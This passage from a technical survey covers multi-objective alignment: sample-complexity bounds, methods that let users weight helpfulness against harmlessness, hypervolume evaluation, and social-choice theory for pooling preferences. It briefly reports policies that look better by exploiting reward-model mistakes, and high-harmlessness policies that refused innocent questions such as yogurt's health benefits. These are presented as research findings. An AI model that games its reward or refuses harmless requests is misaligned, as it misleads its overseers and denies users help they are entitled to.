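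They also trained a small language model to write summaries that were good and factually faithful. SURF reduced the variation in gap size, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean, from 0.65 to 0.30. The ranges for these numbers come from ten batches of 64 test prompts, so they reflect noise in the evaluation, not variation between training runs.

Optimistic linear support was at a disadvantage in these comparisons because it is not designed to space policies evenly. Its purpose is to limit the loss of a user with fixed weights, who gains nothing from extra policies along a straight part of the front. Even spacing is more useful for people who do not know their weights and want to see a range of results. Evenness also depends on the units. If the developers measured helpfulness on a scale of 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, SURF would choose different weights.

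### The data needed for every weighting

If the developers do not know the transition probabilities, they also need enough data to support a good policy for any weights a user might choose. For one fixed reward, the number of samples needed is about

SAH³/ε²

Here ε is the loss in value the developers will accept, and H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. Each of the SA state-action pairs needs about H³/ε² samples, so halving ε quadruples the total.

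In *Accommodating Picky Customers*, Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020) studied how much extra exploration a program needs to serve any weighting chosen later. One of their examples is a self-driving car whose developers cannot know which passengers will want a steady ride and which will want fast acceleration. Their program first explores without any weights, favoring actions it has rarely tried, and then plans for whatever weights it receives without collecting more data. They proved that for m objectives this takes at most about min(m, S) × SAH³/ε² episodes, where an episode is one complete run and H is its length. When m is smaller than the number of states, S, the bound grows in proportion to m.

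Yue Wang proved a much smaller factor for developers with a simulator in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (November 2026). Up to constants and other logarithms, the number of samples that is both necessary and sufficient is

(SAH³/ε²) × min(S, log(em))

The logarithm is natural, so log(em) = 1 + log(m). The table gives the factors for a task with at least 100 states.

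| Objectives | min(m, S) | min(S, log(em)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.6 |

These factors describe how the requirement grows, but they don't give its total size. With 100 states, 10 actions, H = 10 and ε = 0.002, the other logarithms multiply Wang's upper bound by about 6,600, and the proof also uses a constant of about a million.

The theorem bounds only the number of samples from the environment, not the time or storage the program needs to plan for each new user. It assumes that the m rewards are known, so it leaves out any human answers used to fit them. It also leaves out the comparisons needed to find a user's weights. Wang's result therefore reduces the number of samples needed to prepare for every weighting, but not the number of questions people have to answer.

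Its other assumptions are finitely many states and actions, transition probabilities that do not change, rewards between 0 and 1 at every step, and non-negative weights that sum to one. The allowed loss ε can be at most H/4096. With probability at least 3/4, a single dataset is good enough for every weighting and every starting state at once, so a user can choose the weights after seeing the data. Raising the probability of success increases the amount of data needed only logarithmically.

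The two results also use different measures of data. Wu and colleagues count whole episodes, each beginning at a fixed starting state, so the program can learn about a state only by reaching it. Wang counts single observations from a simulator, which lets the developers pick any state and action and see what comes next. The powers of H in the two bounds are therefore not comparable.

Logarithmic growth is also possible with episodes, for an easier goal. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, proved that learning a good policy for each of M known rewards takes at most about log M times as much data as learning one. Their result does not cover mixtures of the rewards. Wang gives an example with three actions worth the same as A, B and C. A and B are enough for people who care about only one objective, but C is best for an even mixture.

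### Why the factor is only logarithmic

The main idea of Wang's upper bound is to approximate any weighting of the m rewards by drawing k of them at random, with probabilities equal to their weights, and averaging the draws. The number of draws needed to match the weighted reward to within η at every state and action depends on η and the number of state-action pairs, but not on m. Similarly, a poll of a thousand people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. With 1,000 pairs and η = 0.1, 415 draws are enough.

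Every weighting is therefore close to one of at most mᵏ averages. A dataset that supports all of these averages supports every weighting with a small additional loss. The amount of data needed to be right about all the averages at once grows with the logarithm of their number, which is at most k log m.

Used directly, this argument would increase the data requirement by a factor of about H²/ε², because matching the rewards finely enough for the final guarantee takes so many draws. Wang avoids this with a technique called chaining, which starts from a coarse approximation of the reward and adds finer and finer corrections. Each finer level has more possible corrections, but they are smaller and vary less, so each takes less data to estimate, which cancels the effect of their larger number. The hardest part of the proof is showing that this works even though the best policy for the exact weights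 may not be the best for the approximations.

The limit of S comes from the number of states. Whatever the reward is, the value of acting optimally is a list of S numbers, one for each state. Being accurate for every possible list takes about S times as much data, and the same data then works for any reward, including every weighting.

For the lower bound, Wang constructs tasks in which each action eventually leads to one of d end states with unknown probabilities. Each subset of the end states has its own reward, so there are 2ᵈ rewards. A program that can find good policies for all of them must have learned the probabilities for all d end states. However it chooses its samples, the data it needs therefore grows with d, which is about the logarithm of the number of rewards.

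### An error in the earlier lower bound

Wu and colleagues also stated a lower bound of about min(m, S) × SAH²/ε² episodes for any method. If this bound were right, the number of episodes needed in their setting would have to grow in proportion to the number of objectives, but Wang found an error in the proof.

The proof uses a small task in which an action leads to one of m end states, and objective i gives a reward of 1 in end state i and 0 elsewhere. Each end state's probability is within ε/m of 1/m. According to a lemma in the paper, a program needs at least about mA/ε² episodes before it can reliably choose an action within ε/12 of the best.

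However, the weights in the lemma have absolute values that sum to one. Switching actions changes each probability by at most 2ε/m, so the weighted reward also changes by at most 2ε/m. With 24 or more objectives, this is at most ε/12, so every action is close enough to the best, and a program could choose at random without collecting any data.

Wu and colleagues adapted the lemma from work on programs that must be ready for any reward. Such a reward can equal 1 in many end states at once, so many small differences in probability add up to a large one. Weights that sum to 1 average the differences instead of adding them up.

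The error does not affect Wu and colleagues' upper bound, and the lower bound could still be true. They say their results extend to weights that are each bounded but need not sum to one, and with such weights the small differences can add up again. But for weights that sum to one, their proof does not establish that the number of episodes must grow in proportion to the number of objectives.

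## Language models that accept weights at run time

Language models have far too many states for developers to compute the exact Pareto front, but developers can still offer users a choice of trade-offs by fine-tuning an existing model (training it further for a particular purpose). The available methods differ mainly in how much training they require and how much computation they use per reply. Some require one training run per weighting, some require one per objective, and some require only one in total. Others skip training and use more computation on every reply.

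### Where the cost falls

The most direct method is to train a separate model for each weighting w by maximizing

E[w · r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is the model's reply, and r(x, y) is the vector of scores that the reward models give the reply. The KL divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from π_ref, the model before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026), covering the weights 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 for two objectives took eleven runs and 102 GPU-hours. Each further weighting adds a run and a model to store.

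Developers can instead train one specialist per objective and combine the specialists afterwards. Rewarded soups, a method that Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, averages their parameters:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …

Multi-objective decoding, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps the specialists separate and mixes their probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word):

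π_w(token) ∝ π₁(token)^w₁ × π₂(token)^w₂ × …

The symbol ∝ means the program rescales the results to add up to one. Averaging parameters produces a single model that runs at normal speed, while mixing probabilities requires running every specialist for every token.

The cheapest option to train is a single weight-conditioned model. Training draws a weighting from some distribution p for each prompt, gives it to the model along with the prompt, and maximizes the average result:

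E over w from p of E[w · r(x, y)], with y drawn from π(· | x, w)

### When mixing specialists works

Mixing output probabilities has a simple justification. For a given prompt, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward chooses each reply with probability

π_w(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(w · r(x, y)/β)

A perfect specialist for objective i follows the same formula with rᵢ in place of w · r. If we raise each specialist's probability to the power wᵢ and multiply the results, the exponents add up to w · r/β. The powers of π_ref multiply to π_ref because the weights sum to one. The product is therefore exactly the best policy for w.

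Suppose the assistant's reference model follows A, B, C and D equally often, and β is 0.1. The helpfulness specialist picks A 98 percent of the time, and the harmlessness specialist picks B 91 percent of the time. Each picks C less than 2 percent of the time. Yet mixing them with equal weights gives C a probability of 45 percent and earns about (0.50, 0.60), because multiplying their probabilities favors options that are not very unlikely under either specialist. Choosing a specialist by coin toss would earn only about (0.51, 0.49).

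With real text the result is approximate, because the program mixes and rescales one token at a time instead of whole replies, and because the specialists are imperfect.

Averaging parameters needs a further assumption. If fine-tuning changes the parameters only slightly, the logarithm of each token's probability changes almost in proportion, so averaging parameters gives nearly the same result as mixing probabilities. After larger changes, averaging works only if the models on the straight line between the specialists' parameters also perform well, a property called linear mode connectivity. The specialists must at least have the same architecture and start from the same model.

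Averaging can fail, as the two-part replies from the discussion of non-convex fronts show. One specialist always answers and the other always refuses. Averaging their single parameter gives a network that chooses at random, separately for each half of the reply, whether to answer or refuse. This network scores half as much on each objective as using one specialist picked by a coin toss. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, averaged models also fell short of the front.

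In *VC-Soup*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute such failures in language models to comparisons where the objectives rank the two responses differently. Training on these comparisons pulls the specialists' parameters in opposing directions. They therefore remove such comparisons before training. With two objectives, the strictest filter they describe keeps only pairs where both reward models score the chosen response higher. This should make the specialists easier to average, but it also discards the examples that show how one objective trades off against the other.

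### Measuring a front by its hypervolume

Researchers usually compare these methods by hypervolume. With two objectives, each policy covers a rectangle with one corner at a reference point and the opposite corner at the policy's value vector. The hypervolume of a set of policies is the total area their rectangles cover, with overlaps counted once. With three objectives, the rectangles become boxes and the hypervolume is the total volume they cover.

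Measured from the origin, the hypervolume of A, B and C is 0.36. C covers 0.6 × 0.6, while A and B lie on the axes and cover no area. The developers could delete A and B without changing the hypervolume, but everyone who weights helpfulness above 0.6 or below 0.4 would lose their best policy. Adding D would raise the hypervolume to 0.405, although no weighting selects D.

The choice of reference point therefore matters. Lee and colleagues set theirs a tenth of the range below the lowest observed score on each objective. For the assistant, that reference point would be (−0.1, −0.1). A and B would then each add 0.04, for a total of 0.57.

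A model can also have a high hypervolume while giving users little choice. A single policy with values (0.65, 0.65) has a hypervolume of 0.42 measured from the origin, more than A, B and C have together. Hypervolume does not depend on which weights produced which policy. A model that returned A to users who asked for harmlessness and B to users who asked for helpfulness would have the same hypervolume as one that did the opposite.

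### Training on the hardest weightings

A weight-conditioned model uses the same parameters for every weighting, so improving its replies for some weightings can make them worse for others. Suppose one group of weightings comes up 10 percent of the time in training. A change that lowers the score by 0.1 for this group and raises it by 0.1 for all other weightings raises the average score by 0.08, so training will favor it.

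Lee and colleagues found that no fixed distribution of weightings worked well in every case. Of the three they tried, the one concentrated near equal weights gave the best Pareto front for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst for humor and helpfulness. Their method, MAESTRO, uses a Dirichlet distribution and changes it during training. The distribution has one positive parameter α for each objective. With two objectives, α values of (1, 1) make all weightings equally likely, (5, 5) favor near-equal weights, and (0.5, 0.5) favor putting most of the weight on one objective.

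Each round of training has two steps:

1. The model answers eight prompts with weights drawn from the current distribution. The program estimates how changing each α would affect the average weighted score, then moves the distribution toward weightings with lower scores. For this step, it scores each reply relative to the others in the batch, so that a reward with larger numbers does not dominate.
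2. The model answers 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution and learns from the weighted sum of the rewards.

The model receives the weights as text before the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", along with a short description of each objective.

One weakness of this design is that the model can score low on a weighting even when it has nothing left to learn there. The assistant's best achievable weighted score is 1 when all the weight is on one objective, but only 0.6 for weights between 0.4 and 0.6. An adversary that selects weightings with low scores would keep choosing weights in that range even if the model were already perfect there. Selecting weightings with high regret would avoid this, but the developers would need to know the best achievable score for each weighting.

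The experiments used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The table gives results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful questions. The ranges are standard deviations over five random seeds. Bone Soups trains its specialists on mixed rewards before averaging them. Rewards-in-Context fine-tunes a model on examples labeled with their reward scores, and users then ask for particular scores. Panacea builds the weights into the model's parameters and trains with a fixed distribution of weightings.

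| Method | GPU-hours | Hypervolume | Weighted score at the worst weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model per weighting | 101.9 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Rewarded soups | 18.5 | 8.79 ± 0.08 | 0.29 ± 0.02 |
| Bone Soups | At least 18.8 | 9.48 ± 0.11 | 0.41 ± 0.02 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 6.60 ± 0.22 | 0.02 ± 0.08 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 7.72 ± 0.32 | 0.32 ± 0.07 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | **10.59 ± 0.22** | **0.76 ± 0.03** |

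One ordinary run took about 9.3 GPU-hours, so MAESTRO saves time simply by needing one run, compared with two for the soups and eleven for the separate models. In the plots, its front matches or exceeds that of the separate models. Wherever it is ahead, the separate runs must have stopped short of their optimum.

MAESTRO's advantage disappeared on summaries of Reddit posts, where the objectives were quality and faithfulness to the original. Its hypervolume was 1.478 ± 0.111, against 1.470 ± 0.026 for Bone Soups. These objectives conflict much less than harmlessness and helpfulness do. Their two reward models ranked 44 percent of response pairs in the same order, close to the 50 percent expected of unrelated scores, compared with only 26 percent for harmlessness and helpfulness.

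Lee and colleagues also took a model trained on one pair of objectives and gave it instructions for another pair. Its scores covered a range four to five times as wide as they did with the same instructions before this training. This is good evidence that MAESTRO teaches a model to follow stated weights in general, at least when both pairs include helpfulness.

### Adapters that learn together

Rewarded soups combines specialists that never trained together. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, keep the averaging but train the parts jointly. Their method, LambdaMix, leaves the original model unchanged and gives each objective an adapter, a small set of added parameters. Each layer of the model then has the parameters

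W(w) = W₀ + s(w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂)

W₀ is the original matrix, s is a constant, and each product BᵢAᵢ is an adapter, stored as two thin matrices to save space.

For each update, the program picks a weighting w, combines the adapters using w, and has the combined model write eight replies to each prompt. It scores every reply on both objectives and standardizes each score within its group of eight. It then weights the scores by w and updates both adapters, so each adapter learns from replies that the two produced together. Training starts at equal weights and gradually includes more extreme ones.

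The table gives hypervolumes for helpfulness and harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF, another dataset of safety prompts. Karouzos and Aletras rescaled the scores, so their numbers cannot be compared with those of Lee and colleagues. The prompted model was trained with the weights written in the prompt. Expert routing trains two specialists and then a router that determines how to combine them.

| Model | LambdaMix | Prompted | Averaged specialists | Expert routing |
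|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.62 | **0.78** |
| Qwen3-4B | **0.79** | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | **0.87** | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | **0.85** | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

LambdaMix used 32,000 training replies, while averaging used 64,000 and expert routing 96,000.

A control experiment on Qwen3.5-9B shows that a method can have a high hypervolume while giving users little choice. Karouzos and Aletras trained the same adapters with both the mixture and the reward weights fixed at one half. Changing the weights afterwards moved the average helpfulness score by only 0.12, compared with 1.93 for LambdaMix. Yet the control's hypervolume of 0.82 was higher than that of any competing method. Almost half of LambdaMix's lead over the best competing method could therefore be achieved without giving users any real choice. Varying only the mixture or only the reward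 weights also gave ranges below 0.2, so LambdaMix's wide range depends on varying both together.

The tables have no error ranges, and one result is hard to explain. The averaged models at the two extremes should be identical to two of the separately trained specialists. But on Olmo 3 7B, the averaged models covered a range of 2.95 in helpfulness, while the specialists covered only 0.53. Small differences between methods on that model may not mean much.

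The two studies also got different results from prompting. Lee and colleagues got a wide range of behavior by putting weights in the prompt, while the prompted version of Qwen3.5-9B changed by only 0.30 in helpfulness. The studies used different models, data and training algorithms, and Karouzos and Aletras used one-tenth the learning rate. Neither study tested the other's method, so it is unclear whether weights work better in the prompt or in the parameters.

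### Adjusting the weights during a reply

MATO needs no training and no reward models. In Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, users describe their objectives in words, such as "use concise language", and give each one a starting weight. The program runs the same language model several times for each token, once without instructions, once with each objective's instruction alone and once with all of them. It estimates how well a token serves objective k by comparing two of these runs:

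R_k = β log [π(token | instruction k) / π(token | no instruction)]

A token that the instruction makes more likely gets a positive score. The program adds up these scores over the reply so far and calculates new weights:

w_k ∝ (starting weight)_k × exp(−R_k/τ)

This formula moves weight from objectives that are doing well to those that are falling behind, and a larger τ keeps the weights closer to their starting values. Suppose a user gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and humor 0.2, and τ is 1, as in the experiments. When helpfulness leads by 1, the weights become 0.60 and 0.40. When it leads by 2, humor has the larger weight, 0.65 to 0.35. The program then mixes the probabilities from the separate instructions, much as multi-objective decoding does, and multiplies the result by the probabilities from the combined instructions. It runs up to 80 rounds of calculation to strengthen the effect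 before it chooses the token.

The main test used 945 questions, each with four objectives drawn from a list of 107. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5 on each objective. With Llama 3.1 8B, MATO's average score was 4.08, against 3.97 for putting all four objectives in the prompt. Its average score on the worst of the four objectives was 3.22, against 2.96. A second AI judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked the methods similarly. The gains are modest. They show better balance among the objectives, but because all four had equal weights, they don't show that users can steer the model by changing the weights.

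Luo and colleagues tested steering separately, using six weightings of helpfulness and humor. MATO produced a better front than the other training-free methods. Those methods scored well but responded poorly to the weights. Trained methods produced smoother fronts but lower scores overall.

MATO took 0.16 seconds per token, while Rewards-in-Context took 0.05 seconds after 3.4 hours of training. If the times are comparable, MATO takes longer overall, even counting training, after about 110,000 tokens, or a few hundred replies. MATO makes most sense when objectives change too often for training to save time overall.

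### Five policies and no weights

All the methods above need someone to supply weights before the model can reply. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes HaM, which learns a small set of varied policies and lets people pick one. The policies share most of a language model but have separate output layers.

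HaM trains the policies together to cover as much hypervolume as possible. For two policies, it maximizes the area of the first rectangle plus the area of the second, minus their overlap. The first two terms reward good policies, and the third penalizes similar ones. If the assistant's developers asked for two of the four policies and measured from the origin, they would get C and D, with a hypervolume of 0.36 + 0.225 − 0.18 = 0.405. A convex coverage set would instead contain A, B and C. With more policies, the formula has a term for every nonempty subset, so five policies need 31 terms.

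In practice, HaM trains on existing replies instead of measuring the rewards of the model's own. It measures how likely each policy is to produce these replies, gives more importance to those with higher rewards, and maximizes the hypervolume of these likelihoods.

Mukherjee and colleagues trained five policies on models with 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters. For harmlessness and humor, HaM's front dominated those of Rewards-in-Context and a weighted-sum baseline in all three tests. For harmlessness and helpfulness, it dominated Rewards-in-Context in only one of three. Each point on their plots is one policy's average on one cluster of similar prompts, so the fronts do not show any policy's average across all prompts. They left out rewarded soups because earlier work had found Rewards-in-Context better. But in later tests by Lee and colleagues, rewarded soups had a higher hypervolume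 than Rewards-in-Context on both pairs of objectives from BeaverTails, though not on the Reddit summaries.

People can choose from HaM's set by reading sample replies instead of turning their preferences into numbers, but they can choose only among its five policies.

### Scores from the models used in training

Most of these fronts are measured with the same reward models that trained the policies, so a policy can look better by exploiting a reward model's mistakes. Lee and colleagues checked for this by rescoring the replies with reward models that no method had trained on. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the front of Rewards-in-Context collapsed.

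The check also exposed a fault in the original harmlessness model, which rewarded refusals even when the question was innocent. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, policies with a high weight on harmlessness refused to describe the health benefits of yogurt. The original model scored these refusals high, while the new one scored them low. A user who asked for more harmlessness would have moved along the measured front and received worse replies.

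Objectives that a program can check avoid this problem. Karouzos and Aletras had models solve math problems while following instructions about format, length or word choice. As the weight on correctness increased from 0 to 1, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy rose from 47 to 95 percent, while its compliance with the instructions fell from 98 to 75 percent. Both scores moved in the intended direction at every step, which is stronger evidence that the weights have a real effect, although the test had only 300 problems.

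Most of the fronts cover two objectives, and a few cover three. Luo and colleagues tried up to ten, again with AI judges, and found that scores generally fell as they added more objectives. Few of the evaluations use human judgments. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) says that human evaluation would be stronger evidence, but uses reward models instead.

### What a stated weight means

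A user who asks the assistant to be 80 percent helpful and 20 percent harmless could reasonably mean at least three things. If the assistant can mix its policies, each meaning leads to a different result.

| Meaning of 80 and 20 percent | Result (helpfulness, harmlessness) |
|---|---|
| An exchange rate: harmlessness counts a quarter as much as helpfulness | (1, 0) |
| Minimum scores of 0.8 and 0.2 | (0.8, 0.3) |
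| A ratio of four to one between the scores | (0.86, 0.21) |

MAESTRO trains on the exchange rate, so this user gets policy A and no harmlessness, though many users would probably expect at least some from a request for 20 percent. MOC, a method by He and colleagues, uses something closer to the second meaning. It also maximizes a weighted sum, but penalizes the model if its average rewards are too far from the stated weights.

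The exchange rate between values also depends on the units of their scores. LambdaMix standardizes each score within a group of replies, so the weights apply to standard deviations instead of the original scores. If helpfulness varies four times as much as harmlessness within a group, equal weights are equivalent to 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on harmlessness in the original units. The exchange rate changes from prompt to prompt because the variation does. If developers estimate weights from someone's comparisons and enter them into such a model, the weights may therefore imply a different trade-off.

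The usual test of control checks whether raising a weight raises the matching score, but not whether the score moves by the right amount. He et al. report that MOC's scores were in the right order across all eleven weightings for both pairs of objectives they tested. But when Karouzos and Aletras reimplemented MOC with a different training algorithm on Qwen3.5-9B, six of the ten increases in the helpfulness weight lowered average helpfulness.

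Averages are also a poor guide to a particular reply. Karouzos and Aletras show LambdaMix's answers to a question about manipulative marketing. The reply with equal weights scored 5.7 for helpfulness and 5.8 for harmlessness, which was worse on both objectives than the reply with all the weight on helpfulness, which scored 8.0 and 7.8.

In *Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a small network chooses the weights from the prompt. Users don't have to state a number, but the weights may not match what they want. Researchers could test the match directly by estimating a person's weights from comparisons, entering them into the model, and asking whether the person prefers the resulting replies to ones produced with slightly different weights. The main experiments on MAESTRO, LambdaMix, MATO and MOC do not include such a test.

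## Combining the values of people who disagree

So far, the weights have come from one person. Most assistants serve many people who would choose different weights, so developers who train a single model have to combine their values. A good theoretical argument supports using one weighted sum for the whole group, but it doesn't determine the weights. In practice, developers usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward to them, which can reverse a preference that everyone shares.

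### Harsanyi's theorem

The best case for a weighted sum comes from economics. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved a theorem about lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it with three premises:

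1. Each person ranks lotteries as expected utility theory requires. This means we can give every outcome a number, the person's utility for it, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average.
2. The overall ranking, which orders lotteries by how good they are for the group as a whole, obeys the same theory.
3. If every person finds one lottery at least as good as another, it is at least as good overall. If someone also strictly prefers it, it is better overall.

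The third premise includes the unanimity axiom, which requires that if everyone prefers a to b, the combined ranking must too. Many papers call this axiom Pareto optimality. From the three premises it follows that the overall ranking maximizes the average of

U = s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ + …

where uᵢ is the utility of person i and every sᵢ is positive.

The proof starts from the third premise, which implies that two lotteries are equally good overall if they give each person the same utility. Overall utility therefore depends only on the list of individual utilities. If we toss a coin between two lotteries, each person's utility is halfway between its two values, and by the second premise, overall utility is also halfway between its two values. Other mixtures work the same way, with the probabilities as weights. Only a weighted sum, possibly with a constant added, always behaves this way, and the rest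 of the third premise makes the weights positive.

If each person's utility is a weighted sum of the objectives, then U is too. Suppose one user of the four-policy assistant puts a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and another puts 0.2 on it. Counting both users equally gives a weight of 0.5, which selects C. So if individual utilities are linear, anyone who accepts the three premises has a reason to want a single weighting for the group.

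### What the theorem leaves open

Any positive values of sᵢ satisfy the premises. If the developers count the first user three times as much as the second, the combined weight on helpfulness becomes (3 × 0.8 + 0.2)/4 = 0.65, and the best policy changes from C to A.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's weights depend on the particular utility functions we start with, so they could change whenever someone's preferences do. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, answered this by proving a version of the theorem for rules that must handle every possible set of utility functions. If the ranking of two options must also depend only on people's utilities for those two, the same weights apply in every case. The weights can still be unequal unless we also require symmetry between people.

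The meaning of equal weights is also unclear. We can measure a person's utilities by offering gambles. The user with a weight of 0.8 finds C as good as a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of B. This places C two-thirds of the way from B to A on that user's utility scale, but the scale's unit is arbitrary. Tripling all of this user's utilities would describe the same preferences, but it would affect an equally weighted sum as if the user were counted three times. Rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 would fix the unit, but it would give a person who barely cares about the choice as much influence as one whose life depends on it.

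Sen and another economist, John Weymark, argue that these utilities might not measure well-being at all. They might only reflect how people feel about risk, in which case their sum is not total well-being. Greaves replies that before decision theory the word "well-being" did not refer to any one precise scale, so Harsanyi was free to choose this one. Even if she is right, we still need a way to compare one person's scale with another's, which she treats as a separate problem.

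The last objection is that a sum ignores how benefits are distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but many people would prefer the first response. Multiplying utilities instead of adding them would favor the first response, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

Concerns about distribution can count against either the second premise or the third. Suppose one user cares only about helpfulness, another cares only about harmlessness, and the developers must choose between A and B. With equal weights, the two policies are equally good overall, and the second premise implies that tossing a coin between them is no better. But tossing a coin gives each user a chance of getting the policy they prefer, which seems fairer than choosing A. The economist Peter Diamond raised this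 kind of objection in 1967.

Both users are indifferent between the coin toss and a policy that is certain to give each of them 0.5, so the third premise implies that the two options are equally good overall. People who value equality for its own sake will prefer the certain option, because the coin toss always leaves one user with everything and the other with nothing. Greaves notes that this is a principled reason to reject the third premise.

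### What pooled comparisons measure

Developers rarely have utilities to add up, so they usually fit a single Bradley-Terry reward to everyone's comparisons. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what happens when those comparisons depend on something the reward model isn't given, such as who made them. They proved that the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, a measure from voting theory that here equals the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers a response to a randomly chosen alternative.

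The result assumes unlimited answers, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a separate score for each response that the fit can set freely. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, a small change in the score of response y cannot reduce the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

average over z of P(y preferred to z) = average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

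where z ranges over all the responses and y counts as tied with itself. The left side is y's Borda count. The right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

Suppose 55 percent of the assistant's users put a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, so they rank the policies A, C, D, B. The other 45 percent put a weight of 0.45 on it and rank them C, B, D, A. Everyone compares the policies without mistakes. The table shows how often each policy wins its comparisons with the others.

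| Policy | All four policies | Only A and C | All four, but the larger group ranks C last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | **55%** | **55%** |
| B | 30% | Not compared | 48% |
| C | **82%** | 45% | 45% |
| D | 33% | Not compared | 52% |

When all four policies are ranked, C gets the highest Borda score even though a majority prefers A to every other policy. Borda favors options that most people find acceptable over options backed by a narrow majority. That seems reasonable here, because the average of the users' weights, 0.5875, also selects C.

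But if the developers compare only A and C, A comes first. The order of A and C in the fitted reward therefore depends on whether B and D are in the data, although neither is anyone's favorite. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models make this problem worse because they often produce many versions of the same answer. The researchers describe a fix that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbors, but developers must then decide how to measure closeness.

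The last column shows that people can gain by answering dishonestly. If everyone in the larger group claims to like C least, they get A.

A Borda count also leaves out how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an assistant that advises high school students on college applications. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students, so the fitted reward discourages the assistant from mentioning it. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers utility by one unit for each of 80 high-income students and raises it by ten for each of 20 low-income students. Total utility rises by 120, but the comparisons go 80 to 20 against mentioning the grant. If the low-income students gained only two units each, total utility would fall by 40, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that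 no method using only such comparisons can always rank options by average utility, however many comparisons it has.

They also identify a case where the fit does rank responses by average utility. This happens if each person's utility for a response is a shared average plus independent random variation, with the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for every response. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition, because students disagree about the grant far more than about most other information.

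Preference data can also leave out which question people were answering, as when developers pool Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful response. A model trained on all the data scored the harmful response higher for 25 percent of the jailbreaks, compared with 4 percent for a model trained only on harmlessness and 52 percent for one trained only on helpfulness.

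They then trained models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. A response that is useful but harmful gets a wide range, because it rates well in one kind of data and poorly in the other. Judging each response by a score near the bottom of its range reduced the rate to 13 percent in the better of two versions. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66 percent, compared with 68 percent for the single-score model.

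### Unanimous preferences that a fitted reward reverses

The Bradley-Terry fit satisfies the unanimity axiom if each response's score can be set independently. When everyone prefers a to b, anyone who prefers b to some third response also prefers a to it, so a has a higher Borda count and therefore a higher score. But a real reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared, so it computes scores from features of each response, and the fit is no longer guaranteed to satisfy the axiom.

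In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest case, which they call linear social choice. Each response has a list of features x. Each voter has a vector v and prefers responses with a higher v · x. The developers must choose one vector θ and score every response by θ · x. If the features are scores on the objectives, θ is a weighting, except that its entries can be negative and need not sum to one. In practice the features are usually numbers that a language model computes from the text.

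Ge and colleagues test the fitted reward against two axioms, unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. The second says that if a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and some θ can produce it, the fitted reward must produce it too. In the last example the majority ranking is A, C, D, B, so even the fit with free scores fails this axiom, because it puts C first.

They proved that fitting a linear reward with the Bradley-Terry penalty, or any of a broad class of other convex penalties, can violate both axioms even if every voter compares every pair. Their example starts with responses at (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). A majority ranks them in that order and the other voters rank them in reverse. With a suitable majority, the best fit puts all its weight on the first feature, because that is enough to match how the votes are split. They then add a slightly shifted copy of each response.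 The copy of (0, 0) has slightly less of the first feature and slightly more of the second. Both groups prefer this copy to the original, the majority because it cares more about the second feature and the minority because it dislikes the first. But the fitted reward gives the second feature little weight, so it ranks the copy lower.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the published proof contains an incorrect vector but that the result holds once the vector is corrected. For example, the majority could have the vector (1, 4) and the minority (−1, 0), with the copy at (−0.01, 0.005). Both groups then prefer the copy by 0.01.

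### One voter and a limited budget

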